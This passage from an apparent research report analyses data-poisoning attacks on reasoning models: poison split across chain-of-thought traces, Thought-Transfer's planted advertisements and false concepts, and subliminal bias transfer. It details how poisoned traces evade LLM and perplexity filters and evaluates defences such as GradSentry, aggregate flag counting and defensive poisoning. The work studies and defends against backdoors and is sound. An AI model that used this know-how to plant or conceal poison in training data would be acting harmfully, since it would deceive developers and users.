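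The largest group, with 42 entries, was "incorrect calculations or conclusions", which could describe almost any bad trace. Another 28 entries were contradictions in reasoning. Several other groups concerned the subject of the poison, including 35 entries about longest increasing subsequences, 25 about strictly increasing ones, and 20 about subsequences that rise and then fall. Someone who already knew what the attacker had done would recognize these topics, but anyone else might conclude that the dataset's author had made mistakes on a difficult type of programming exercise.

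Half of the examples in this test were poisoned, so the subsequence groups would be much smaller in a realistic dataset. The counts are also doubtful, because the 20 groups contain 331 entries while the flag rates imply only about 230 flagged examples. DeepSeek-R1 must have counted some descriptions more than once or got the totals wrong.

### What a flag is worth

Someone who uses the filter needs to know how likely a flagged example is to be poisoned. This depends on the two error rates and on how much poison the dataset contains. If p is the poisoned share of the dataset, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

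poisoned share of flagged examples = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The experiment with the most poison used 1,000 clean examples and 210 poisoned ones, so p was 17.4%. On the interval problems, the filter would flag about 134 of the poisoned examples (T = 63.8%) and 439 of the clean ones (F = 43.9%). About 23% of the 573 flagged examples would be poisoned, compared with 17.4% of examples chosen at random, so a flag gives little information about whether an example is poisoned.

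An attacker who poisons a large public dataset would probably control a much smaller share. Suppose 100 examples in 10,000 are poisoned. The filter would flag 64 of them along with 4,346 clean ones, so a person checking the flagged examples by hand would have to read about 69 long traces for every poisoned one.

| Poisoned set | Poisoned share of flagged examples, at 17.4% poison | The same, at 1% poison | Poisoned examples left after deleting all flagged ones |
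|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 32% | 2.2% | 3 of 210 |
| Intervals | 23% | 1.4% | 76 of 210 |
| Subsequences | 24% | 1.5% | 70 of 210 |

A defender could skip the checking and delete everything the filter flags. With the interval poison, this would discard 44% of the clean data and leave 36% of the poison, so the poisoned share would fall only from 17.4% to about 12%. Foerster and colleagues did not train a model on filtered data, so we don't know whether the remaining 76 poisoned examples would still have an effect.

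The product set is more encouraging, because deleting the flagged examples would leave only three poisoned ones. A model trained on 30 poisoned examples had never hopped to another problem, so the deletion would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

The defender would still lose 439 of the 1,000 clean examples, and it is hard to say how much that matters. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 of their original examples was not substantially better than training on their chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 random examples was much worse. The harm therefore depends on which examples the filter removes. If it tends to remove long traces on difficult problems, it may remove the ones that Muennighoff and colleagues worked hardest to find.

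The filter is also slow. At an average of 45 seconds per example, checking 114,000 examples one at a time would take 59 days. Running many checks at once would shorten the wait but require the same amount of computation. Newer models may well be faster and better at following long arguments, so these figures could already be out of date. But clean data would still contain mistakes, and even a better model would need some way to tell them from an attacker's.

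### Thought-Transfer, an attack that was not split

Foerster and colleagues tested filtering only on poison that was split across examples, so their results cannot show whether the splitting made it harder to find. The nearest comparison is Thought-Transfer (Chaudhari and colleagues, January 2026), which also changes only the reasoning traces but puts the whole unwanted behaviour in each poisoned example.

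The trace in a poisoned example keeps its main line of reasoning and gains a passage about something else, such as a product recommendation. One version of the attack puts this passage after the original reasoning, and the other uses a language model to blend the two so that the change of subject is less abrupt. The trained model shows the behaviour when users ask about a target subject that none of the training questions covers.

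In most of the experiments, the researchers poisoned 10 organic chemistry problems among the 1,000 examples of the s1 dataset, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the whole set. For the programming test, they poisoned 200 of 20,000 examples. They then asked the model 100 questions about the target subject and counted how many final answers showed the behaviour. The table gives the results for the blended version.

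| Behaviour | Subject of the user's question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional textbook | Learning organic chemistry | 79% |
| Recommend a particular VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic | Online privacy | 69% |
| State that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic (a property of some ring-shaped molecules) | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its users | Online privacy | 22% |
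| Import an unverified code library in place of the usual one | Programs that collect data from websites | 98% |

The original model never showed any of the behaviours in the first four rows. In the textbook and aromaticity tests, the poisoned models did not show the behaviour when asked about unrelated subjects. The version that added the passage at the end did as well with the textbook (78.7%) but worse with the false statement about aromaticity (34.3%).

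False concepts were harder to plant than advertisements. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest this is because a false concept has to compete with correct information from the model's earlier training, while an advertisement contradicts nothing. Letting the model reason for longer made little difference to the advertisement. Raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens lowered the false concept's success rate by 12%, but the false claim reappeared when the model could use 4,096 tokens or more.

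The behaviour was also hard to remove after training, which makes it more important to catch the poison beforehand. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the success rate of one attack only from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model, training on preferred solutions to mathematics problems lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%.

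Ordinary testing would not help with that, because the poisoned models scored higher than the original on standard tests. The original had no reasoning training, so the gain presumably comes from the good reasoning in the dataset, not the poison.

### How well filters found it

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two filters on 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples. One measured perplexity, on the theory that tampering makes text less predictable. At a setting that caught 15% of the poisoned examples, it also flagged 18% of the clean ones, so it did about as well as choosing examples at random.

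The other was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which scored the consistency of each example from 1 to 10. A score lets the defender choose how strict to be, which DeepSeek-R1's yes-or-no verdict did not allow. The instructions were also more lenient than those Foerster and colleagues had used. Gemini was told to flag only irrelevant material and to ignore any branch of reasoning that was sensible to consider, even if it was not the best route.

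With the threshold set to flag 2% of clean examples, the filter caught 4% of the poisoned ones. In a test of this size, that means it flagged four poisoned examples and two clean ones. At a looser threshold that flagged 14% of clean examples, it caught 41% of the poison in the version with the added passage, but only 18% in the blended version. Blended poison was hardest to find when the advertisement and the original problem were both about chemistry.

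A filter with these rates would do little to protect the s1 dataset. At the looser threshold, it would remove about 139 of the 990 clean examples and leave eight of the ten blended ones. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that designing an effective defence is still an open problem.

The test's figures are less certain because the poisoned examples were all organic chemistry problems, while the clean ones came from physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. The subject could therefore explain some of the difference in scores, or the lack of one. Clean chemistry problems would have been a better comparison.

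Filters have also missed poison in ordinary question-and-answer data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a collection of mathematics problems, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The test applied each of three methods of detecting unusual text to the questions, to the answers and to both together. It also used a language model to judge quality. Most of these configurations found no poison. The best one looked only at the answers and still missed most of the poisoned examples. The poisoned text was relevant and well written, so there was little unusual about it to detect.

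A filter can fail even when it has a full description of the attack. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model with a hidden preference for a subject, such as the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable approval of it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country. None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data reliably stopped this. One defence was a language model that was given the target and the method. It removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", apparently because the phrase is British, but the effect survived.

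Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognize which of four subjects the writing model had favoured, if any. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which suggests that a single answer contained very little evidence of the bias. Every example in the main experiments came from the biased model, which made the attack easier because a filter could remove many of them and still leave thousands.

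Nobody split this attack on purpose, but its effect was spread thinly over many examples. It is therefore a less clear case of poison contained whole in one example than Thought-Transfer, where a reader can find the advertisement in a single trace.

### Whether splitting made the difference

The filter results do not establish Foerster and colleagues' claim that splitting poison across examples makes it significantly harder to detect. The last column of the table is the difference between the two rates, which would be zero for a filter that chose at random.

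| Filter | Poison | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Split, products | 98.6% | 43.9% | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Split, subsequences | 66.8% | 43.9% | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Split, intervals | 63.8% | 43.9% | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole, added at the end | 41% | 14% | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole, blended | 18% | 14% | 4 |
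| Perplexity | Whole | 15% | 18% | −3 |

The filters did badly on poison that was never split, and their best result in the table is for a split attack. The results also vary more within each kind of poison than they appear to between the two kinds. How openly a trace departs from its question seems to matter more than whether the poison was split. The product examples make an absurd claim and the added advertisements change the subject abruptly, while the interval examples and blended advertisements do neither.

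We also can't conclude that splitting makes poison easier to find, because the two tests used different models, instructions, clean examples, kinds of poison and levels of strictness. The lenient instructions might have led Gemini to excuse a hop between two similar problems as a sensible branch, but nobody has tried that filter on split poison.

A fair test would put the same unwanted behaviour into training examples both whole and in pieces, then run the same filter on each version along with the same clean data. De Gaspari and colleagues made such a comparison for ransomware, so they had good reason to attribute the collapse in detection to the splitting. No published study appears to have done this for reasoning traces. Foerster and colleagues include a diagram of an unsplit attack, in which one example links the first problem directly to the third, but they did not run their filter on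 such examples.

The closest matched comparison in machine learning is by Lian and colleagues, although their filters examined model updates instead of text. Splitting the trigger did not help attackers get past these filters. In tests on small colour photographs, one filter accepted 58.2% of the malicious updates trained on pieces of the trigger and 63.5% of those trained on the whole trigger. Two other filters also accepted slightly fewer of the updates trained on pieces. However, splitting the composite triggers for language models did help against part-by-part inspection. Neither result shows what would happen with a false argument spread over several reasoning traces.

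Reading one example at a time can also fail when the attacker has not split anything, because the effect of an example depends on the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues found this with both lists of numbers and bird names. In the bird experiment, the poison was 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. A model trained on these alone wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in at most 10% of its replies to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the figure rose to 71.9%.

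Neither an old bird name given as an answer nor a user named Michael looks suspicious. Even a defender who trained a test model on the 600 examples to see their effect would have found little wrong with them.

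## What joins the pieces together, and how reliably?

Pieces that pass inspection do no harm until something combines them. In return-oriented programming, the processor combines them by following the addresses on the stack exactly. If the attacker has listed the right addresses, the hundredth gadget runs as reliably as the first. A wrong address will usually crash the program, but an attacker can test the chain on a similar computer first.

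The parts of split malware are ordinary programs, and their author also writes the code that coordinates them. This coordination is about as reliable as other software, though the result can depend on the machine. The build script in the xz backdoor assembled the hidden code only under certain conditions, and two operating systems can reassemble the same overlapping packets into different messages.

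An attacker who poisons training data depends on the developer's training run to turn the examples into habits, and then on the trained model to act on several of those habits in the right order. Because the model chooses each word of its trace partly at random, the same question may produce a hop one time and none the next. Chaudhari and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the victim's exact model, the training settings or whether further training will follow. Foerster and colleagues also allow for an attacker who trains the model themselves and could at least test it before uploading it.

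| Attack | What joins the pieces | Who controls the joining | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-oriented programming | The processor | The attacker, after the hijack | An address is wrong, or a check stops the program |
| Split malware | Messages between processes, or a script | The attacker | One part stops, or the machine is not as expected |
| Attacks split among packets | The receiving computer | The receiver's operating system, by fixed rules | The receiver reassembles the pieces differently |
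| Decomposed reasoning poison | Training, then the model's own reasoning | The developer and the trained model | The model doesn't learn a link, doesn't follow it, or returns to the question |

### Many examples, one hidden fact

Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to use and combine information that was in its training data but is not in the prompt. A model without this ability might learn each link of a poisoned chain but could not connect them.

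*Connecting the Dots* (2024) contains some of the clearest evidence that models can join pieces of information spread across their training data. In its main experiment, researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each. Every example gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single example identifies the city. One distance places it on a circle, a second narrows it to two points at most, and a third usually shows which is correct, apart from small errors the researchers had added. When asked for the city's real name, the models gave the right one 56% of the time, without writing any reasoning.

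Another experiment used coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so one example contains almost no evidence. The models were not very accurate when questioned about the coins, but the probabilities they assigned to the two possibilities identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

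GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Training used many more examples, but performance barely improved between 10 and 200 examples in the prompt, so the difference in number probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Training can apparently extract a pattern that the same model fails to detect from a sample of the data in its prompt.

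These experiments are a strong counterexample to the idea that harmless pieces rarely add up to anything. But they are an easier case than a chain of false equivalences, because thousands of mutually consistent examples pointed to the same hidden fact and the model already knew a lot of geography. Foerster and colleagues similarly write that in earlier work every piece of evidence helped answer one coherent question, while their own poison requires the model to move through several problems in sequence, against mathematical logic.

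Results from the same 2024 work suggest that the difference matters. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 learned simple functions, such as "add 14", from example inputs and outputs. It could often write the definition of a single function, but when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%.

### Questions that take two steps

Researchers usually study chains with "two-hop" questions, where each hop is a legitimate step from one fact to the next. This report calls them "two-step" questions to avoid confusion with the hops in poisoned traces. Suppose a model has learned from separate examples that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it has to combine the two facts.

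In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the models how to handle such questions. The other 243 were for testing. All four models recalled the single facts. They did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

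Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the cause in the training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. For one group of people, the text also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers tried nine ways of writing these statements, and none helped with the other group, for whom the text gave only single facts.

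| What the model had to combine | Study | Correct when answering immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts from separate examples | Balesni and colleagues | No better than chance |
| Two invented facts from the same training document | Balesni and colleagues | Better than chance |
| One invented fact and one real fact from pre-training | Balesni and colleagues | About 20% |
| Two facts about people who also appeared in combined statements | Karmim and colleagues | Up to 76% |
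| Two facts about people who appeared only in single facts | Karmim and colleagues | 1–2% |
| Three facts about either group | Karmim and colleagues | 1–2% |

Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the low scores. One model in Karmim and colleagues' study correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group but only about 1% of the two-step questions. In Balesni and colleagues' test with one real fact, the models knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If they had always combined the facts they knew, they would have got roughly 64% of the two-step questions right.

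How reliably a model combines two facts also depends on the kind of fact that links them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the best models tested combined 80% of pairs when the linking fact was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

A plausible explanation is that language models pass each word through a fixed stack of layers, in order. To answer the question about Russ at once, the lower layers have to find Hay, and the upper layers then have to get from Hay to Showing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on symbolic facts and examined both stages. The lower layers did find the linking fact. But when a model learns only the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers find Showing by themselves and its upper layers only turn the result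 into a word, so the training doesn't teach the upper layers to look up a birthplace.

The researchers' model failed whenever it had learned the second fact only in isolation, but it could succeed when it had learned only the first fact that way. It handled every combination after they changed its design so that information passed through the same layers twice.

### Why longer chains are weaker

Each extra link makes the task harder in several ways, the simplest being that errors compound. If each link works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of two links works 64% of the time and a chain of ten only 11%. A processor avoids this problem because its links work essentially every time.

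A model that answers without writing out its reasoning also needs enough layers to carry out every step. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on questions of two, three and four steps. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. If three-step questions required ten times as much data as two-step questions, four-step questions would require a hundred times as much. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

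General training on ordinary text does not quickly solve the problem either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a very simple two-step test in which the prompt supplied the facts and guessing would be right a third of the time. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens. Only the largest did noticeably better than guessing, scoring about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

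The largest commercial models have since improved quickly. By late 2026 the best of them could answer some four- or five-step questions without writing out any reasoning, at least when the questions were about real-world facts. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest ones can combine.

Most of these results concern models that must answer immediately. A poisoned reasoning model writes down the name of each new problem before working on it, so it doesn't have to hold the linking step internally. Balesni and colleagues' models combined separate facts well when they could write out the intermediate step. The difficulty of silent two-step reasoning therefore can't be the main reason Foerster and colleagues saw so few full chains.

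Compounding errors can't explain it either, because the model usually hopped onward from the second problem when it started there, but rarely when it had hopped there.

A likelier reason is that each poisoned example hopped once and then stayed on the new problem, so a model that imitates those examples will do the same. It has learned what to do when a user asks about the second problem, but not when its own reasoning has moved there. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a model had learned a fact in one position and could not use it in another, although here the positions are in the written text.

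Training can also produce links that nobody planted. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a model draws both useful and false inferences from new facts by the same mechanism, associating concepts with one another. That would fit the hops that ran backwards or ended at Fermat numbers, since an association has no fixed direction and need not be true. A gadget chain has no equivalent, because the processor never adds addresses to it.

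### Did the model correct itself?

Even when a trace ended on the wrong problem, the answer usually addressed the right one. Foerster and colleagues suggest, as one of two explanations, that reasoning models detect inconsistencies in their traces and reason their way back to the question.

They did find traces that discuss the mismatch between the two problems. One goes back and forth over whether the task is to multiply Fibonacci numbers or whole numbers, and brings up a possible mistranslation from Chinese and what the user intended. The model then solves the Fibonacci problem, which is the wrong one, so an explicit objection doesn't always lead to a correction.

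Such objections were also rare. Foerster and colleagues counted 17 in 680 traces, or 2.5%, in the run with the most poison. For at least 199 of that run's 400 test questions, the trace ended on another problem but the answer did not follow it. Even if all 17 objections had occurred in those cases and succeeded, they would explain fewer than one in ten of them.

Unstated corrections were probably more common. Some traces ignored a hop or returned to the original problem without comment, but the main count excludes traces that returned before the end. These corrections could therefore reduce the number of poisoned traces without explaining why the rest had so little effect on the answers.

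Other research suggests that reasoning models are not very good at recovering from a detour. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading text into models' reasoning and let them continue. One type of text resembled a hop because it solved a slightly different question. For example, the task might be to find the value at 8 of a degree-5 polynomial, while the inserted reasoning found the value at 6 of a degree-3 polynomial.

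When the researchers showed the models such text and asked whether it addressed the right question, most could tell that it did not. But the same text lowered their scores considerably when it appeared in their own reasoning. Prompting them to think again helped, but they still scored far lower than when they started fresh. In three model families, larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short passages about an unrelated question. One of these families consisted of models fine-tuned on a later version of the s1 dataset.

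Unlike those models, Foerster and colleagues' model was trained on examples in which a correct answer follows a misleading trace, and it recovered far more often. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but a general ability to self-correct would not easily explain the gap.

### The gap between reasoning and answer

Foerster and colleagues' second explanation is that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reaches its answer. They cite tests in which a prompt contained a problematic hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its reasoning 59% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 81% of the time, even when the hint affected what they did. Those tests found influences missing from the written reasoning, whereas here the model writes out reasoning that its answer does not reflect.

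Foerster and colleagues suggest that the special markers around the answer switch the model between poisoned and correct logic. The model may have learned to associate the marker that opens the reasoning with the poisoned logic, and the marker that opens the answer with the correct logic. A few traces contained extra markers by mistake, and the subject often changed at each of them. This is suggestive, but they present the idea as a hypothesis based on a few unusual examples.

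The poison may have failed to carry over for a simpler reason, which they partly concede. Every poisoned example had a correct answer, so training rewarded the model for answering correctly after a misleading trace. They write that "perhaps it is to be expected" that the poison did not carry over, and that their training should in principle have taught the model to ignore the poisoned parts.

One of their own variants supports this. It poisoned the traces for all three links but replaced only the third link's answers with answers to the wrong problem, leaving the other answers correct. The model then answered the wrong problem on 84% of test questions for the third link and about 14% for the other two, which was no higher than before.

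Researchers who were not studying attacks have also found that models can learn good answers from bad traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each trace was valid. Models trained on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace was unrelated to its maze, solved about as many mazes as models trained on correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

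*Position* (2025) reports a similar result for existing language models fine-tuned to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed those trained on correct traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which appears to summarize the same experiment, adds that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems.

The maze results show that a model can answer correctly after a bad trace without correcting itself, because it can learn the link between question and answer directly and make little use of the trace. The comparison with poisoning is imperfect, since a trace from another maze is merely irrelevant, while a poisoned trace is designed to steer the model towards a particular wrong problem.

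The two explanations are also compatible. The gap is a feature of the poisoned model's behavior, and training on clean answers may have caused or widened it. If so, much of the robustness that Foerster and colleagues attribute to reasoning came from the attacker's decision to keep the answers clean. Clean answers hide the poison from anyone who checks them, but they also train the model to answer correctly.

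### Where clean answers gave no protection

Thought-Transfer shows that this protection does not always hold. Its training answers were also clean, but the attack changed between 22% and 98% of final answers on its target subjects.

The difference may come from which questions had correct answers in the training data. Foerster and colleagues tested their model on the same problems that appeared in the poisoned examples, with new numbers and wording, so training had also paired those problems with correct answers. Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned chemistry problems and then asked about online privacy. Their training data contained correct answers to the chemistry problems but none to the privacy questions, so it did not teach the model to drop the planted habit when answering questions about privacy.

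What the model learned in pre-training probably matters too. Foerster and colleagues suggest that mathematical knowledge from pre-training is hard to override, and Chaudhari and colleagues give a similar reason why false concepts succeeded less than advertisements. Many products could reasonably appear in a recommendation, whereas a factorial has only one correct value.

More capable models were not better protected in Chaudhari and colleagues' tests. Within one model family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained more from the reasoning data than the smaller ones, and the attack succeeded more often on them. The planted behaviour and the benchmark scores also rose together during training and levelled off at about the same point. The training that taught the model to reason from the examples also connected the poison to new subjects, so a developer could not easily have kept the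 reasoning and avoided the planted behaviour by stopping early.

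## Does inspecting the whole work where inspecting the parts fails?

A filter that judges items one at a time can only work if bad items differ from good ones when seen alone. Suppose there are two pairs of fair coins. The coins in the first pair land independently, while those in the second always land the same way. Someone who sees only one coin from each pair will see heads half the time from both, however long they watch. Someone who sees both coins in each pair can soon tell the pairs apart, because two independent coins have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on ten tosses in a row.

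The same limit applies to a filter's error rates. Let P(A) be the probability that a clean example belongs to some set A of possible examples, and Q(A) the probability that a poisoned one does. For any filter with true positive rate T and false positive rate F,

T − F ≤ the largest value of Q(A) − P(A), over all possible sets A

If poisoned examples have the same distribution as clean ones, even the best possible filter does no better than chance when judging each example separately. This is the case for the borrowed code in return-oriented programming, which is identical in programs that are under attack and programs that are not. More computing power can't help there, but inspecting several items together can.

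### Rules that no single run can break

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a theory of security rules that apply only to a program's whole set of possible runs, called T. A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" can still be checked one run at a time. If P is the set of runs that obey the rule, the program is acceptable when every run in T is also in P, so a single run outside P proves a violation.

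Other rules don't work this way. If a rule limits the average response time over all runs, a slow run is acceptable as long as there are enough fast ones. Noninterference requires that commands from users with a high security clearance don't affect what users with a low clearance see. To judge a run that contains a secret command, the checker has to know whether the program could produce the same public results without it. Clarkson and Schneider call these more general rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, so it accepts or rejects T as a whole. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives a simpler example. The record of one route shows whether a system reached its destination, but nobody can tell whether that route was the shortest without seeing the others.

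Removing behaviour from a program can also break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always reveals the secret, even though it could already do everything it does now.

Their theory concerns programs, but the effect of a training example can also depend on the other examples. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used had no visible effect alone but had a strong effect alongside ordinary lists. A defender who deletes suspicious examples may therefore change how the remaining ones affect the model.

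Checking combinations takes much more work as the number of parts grows. In the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, a reader needs three poisoned examples, one for each link, to see the whole chain. Their largest training set had 1,210 examples, which gives about 295 million possible groups of three.

### Adding up weak evidence

Published reasoning poison does not reach the theoretical limit. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 63.8% to 98.6% of the split poison, depending on the problem set, but only 43.9% of the clean examples. One flag is weak evidence, but a defender could count the flags across the whole dataset and check whether there are too many, much as LaPointe's machine-wide ransomware detector added up file activity. The count would not show which examples were poisoned.

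The table applies the measured rates to a dataset of 1,210 examples. It is only an illustration and assumes that flags are independent of one another.

| Contents of the dataset | Expected flags | Excess over clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,210 clean | 531 | 0 |
| 1,000 clean, 210 poisoned (intervals) | 573 | 42 |
| 1,000 clean, 210 poisoned (subsequences) | 579 | 48 |
| 1,000 clean, 210 poisoned (products) | 646 | 115 |

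Chance alone would make the count for clean data vary by about 17 flags (one standard deviation). Foerster and colleagues measured the clean rate on only 210 examples, which adds a larger uncertainty of about 3.4 percentage points, or 41 flags in a dataset of this size. Together, the two sources of error come to about 45 flags. The excess for the interval and subsequence poison is about that size, so it could easily be due to chance. Only the excess for the product poison is well above that, at more than two and a half times the combined error.

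A defender could reduce the uncertainty by measuring more clean examples, but these would have to be comparable with the suspect data. The interval poison raises the share of flagged examples by only 3.5 percentage points, and a slightly harder set of questions might raise it as much. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the poisoned examples in each set are variations on four problems and the filter may tend to flag or miss many of them together.

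Counting works less well on large datasets if the number of poisoned examples stays the same. With 114,000 clean examples, 210 interval examples would add only about 42 flags to a total of roughly 50,000, which varies by about 168 by chance. Even the product poison would add too few flags to stand out from that variation.

### Measuring an example's effect on the model

A filter can get more evidence from each example by measuring how training on it would change the model. GradSentry, the filter by Zhao and colleagues that found every composite trigger, calculates each example's gradient, the set of adjustments that training on it would make to the model's final layer. Training on a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, so the adjustments are concentrated in a few directions. Training on a poisoned example also has to link the trigger to the planted output, which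 spreads the adjustments over more directions.

The filter measures this spread with an entropy:

H = −(1/log k) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum covers the k = 16 strongest directions, and pᵢ is direction i's share of their total strength. H is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The filter plots the distribution of H across the whole dataset, looks for a low peak and a high peak, and discards the examples whose H is above the valley between them.

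Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on four question-answering datasets, with four kinds of backdoor each. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. The filter found every poisoned example in all 16 tests and reduced the success rate to zero. Judging by its scores, it also flagged 8–10% of the clean examples on one dataset. It needs 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so it could check 114,000 short examples in less than two hours. DeepSeek-R1 would take 59 days to check the same number of reasoning traces one at a time.

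It is unclear how much of this would carry over to reasoning poison. Every attack in the tests made the model add the same misleading text and link to its answer, and the filter's design relies on the poison changing the output. Decomposed reasoning poison leaves the answer unchanged and alters one part of a trace that may be thousands of words long. The model also learns to write the traces, so the gradient might still contain a sign of the poison, but the ordinary reasoning around it could hide it.

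Comparing examples with one another does not guarantee better results than measuring the right thing about each one. GradSentry scores each example separately and uses the rest of the dataset only to set the threshold. Two older filters that group examples by comparing them did not do clearly better. On the dataset where GradSentry was least precise, one missed 10–11% of the poisoned examples but flagged almost no clean ones. The other found all the poisoned examples, but roughly two thirds of the examples it flagged were clean.

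Another approach is to trace a trained model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Influence-based attribution is meant to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, but no published study appears to have tried it on decomposed reasoning poison. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a less direct method, based on the observation that models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. After training on the whole dataset, the model therefore makes smaller errors on most of the poisoned examples.

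Some clean examples have equally small errors, so a fixed threshold can't separate them from the poisoned ones. The method deliberately strengthens the backdoor. It keeps the half of the data with the smallest errors and trains the model to forget the other half, which makes the poisoned examples easier to detect. The developer uses the resulting model to filter the data, then trains a fresh model on what remains.

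A test of this method on Foerster and colleagues' data would need care, because a fine-tuned Qwen model wrote the poisoned traces and a Google model wrote the clean ones. A Qwen model might make smaller errors on the poisoned traces just because a similar model wrote them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding the poison

A developer may not need to identify the poisoned examples. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose defensive poisoning, in which the developer adds harmless backdoors to the training data. They used four triggers, each paired with a string of random words and placed in 1% of the examples. They aim to make the model represent the attacker's backdoor and the developer's in the same way. The developer then trains the model to respond normally to the four known triggers, which should also disable the attacker's unknown one.

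Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a collection of 52,000 general instructions so that a trigger would make the model reply rudely. They tried four kinds of trigger on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 49–96% of test instructions before the defence and on less than 1% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples used in the second stage was much less dependable, as the attack still succeeded between 2% and 95% of the time. The defence reduced the larger model's performance on normal instructions by one to six percentage points, in addition to the reduction caused by the poisoning.

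The method depends on the two kinds of backdoor being similar enough to merge. That seems plausible when the triggers are rare words, inserted sentences or unusual phrasing. But in decomposed reasoning poison, an ordinary mathematics problem makes the model think about a different problem, and the model may not represent this in the same way as a strange word that sets off gibberish.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, studied almost the reverse of splitting. They embedded complete harmful questions and answers inside longer, harmless training examples, and models that screen examples for harmful content then detected substantially fewer of them. The filter receives the whole harmful item, but too much innocent text surrounds it. Their defence changes the training process to control what the model learns from individual tokens,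 rather than from each example as a whole.

A few training methods target reasoning specifically. Truong and Le taught models to notice suspicious text in a prompt and ignore it. Hu and colleagues' method, Thought Purity, uses rewards during training to teach a model to flag and bypass harmful reasoning. Both depend on the model recognizing the planted reasoning while it works. Foerster and colleagues' model did object to a hop, but only rarely.

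### Testing the trained model

Fendley and colleagues distinguish between how hard an attack is to detect in the data and how hard it is to detect in the trained model. Poison that is hard to find in the data may still cause obvious behaviour in a model trained on it. Some detectors therefore ignore the data and check the model for signs of a backdoor. For example, Lyu (2025) found in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* that trigger words draw an unusual amount of a backdoored model's attention. This sign may be absent when the trigger is a whole question, however it is worded.

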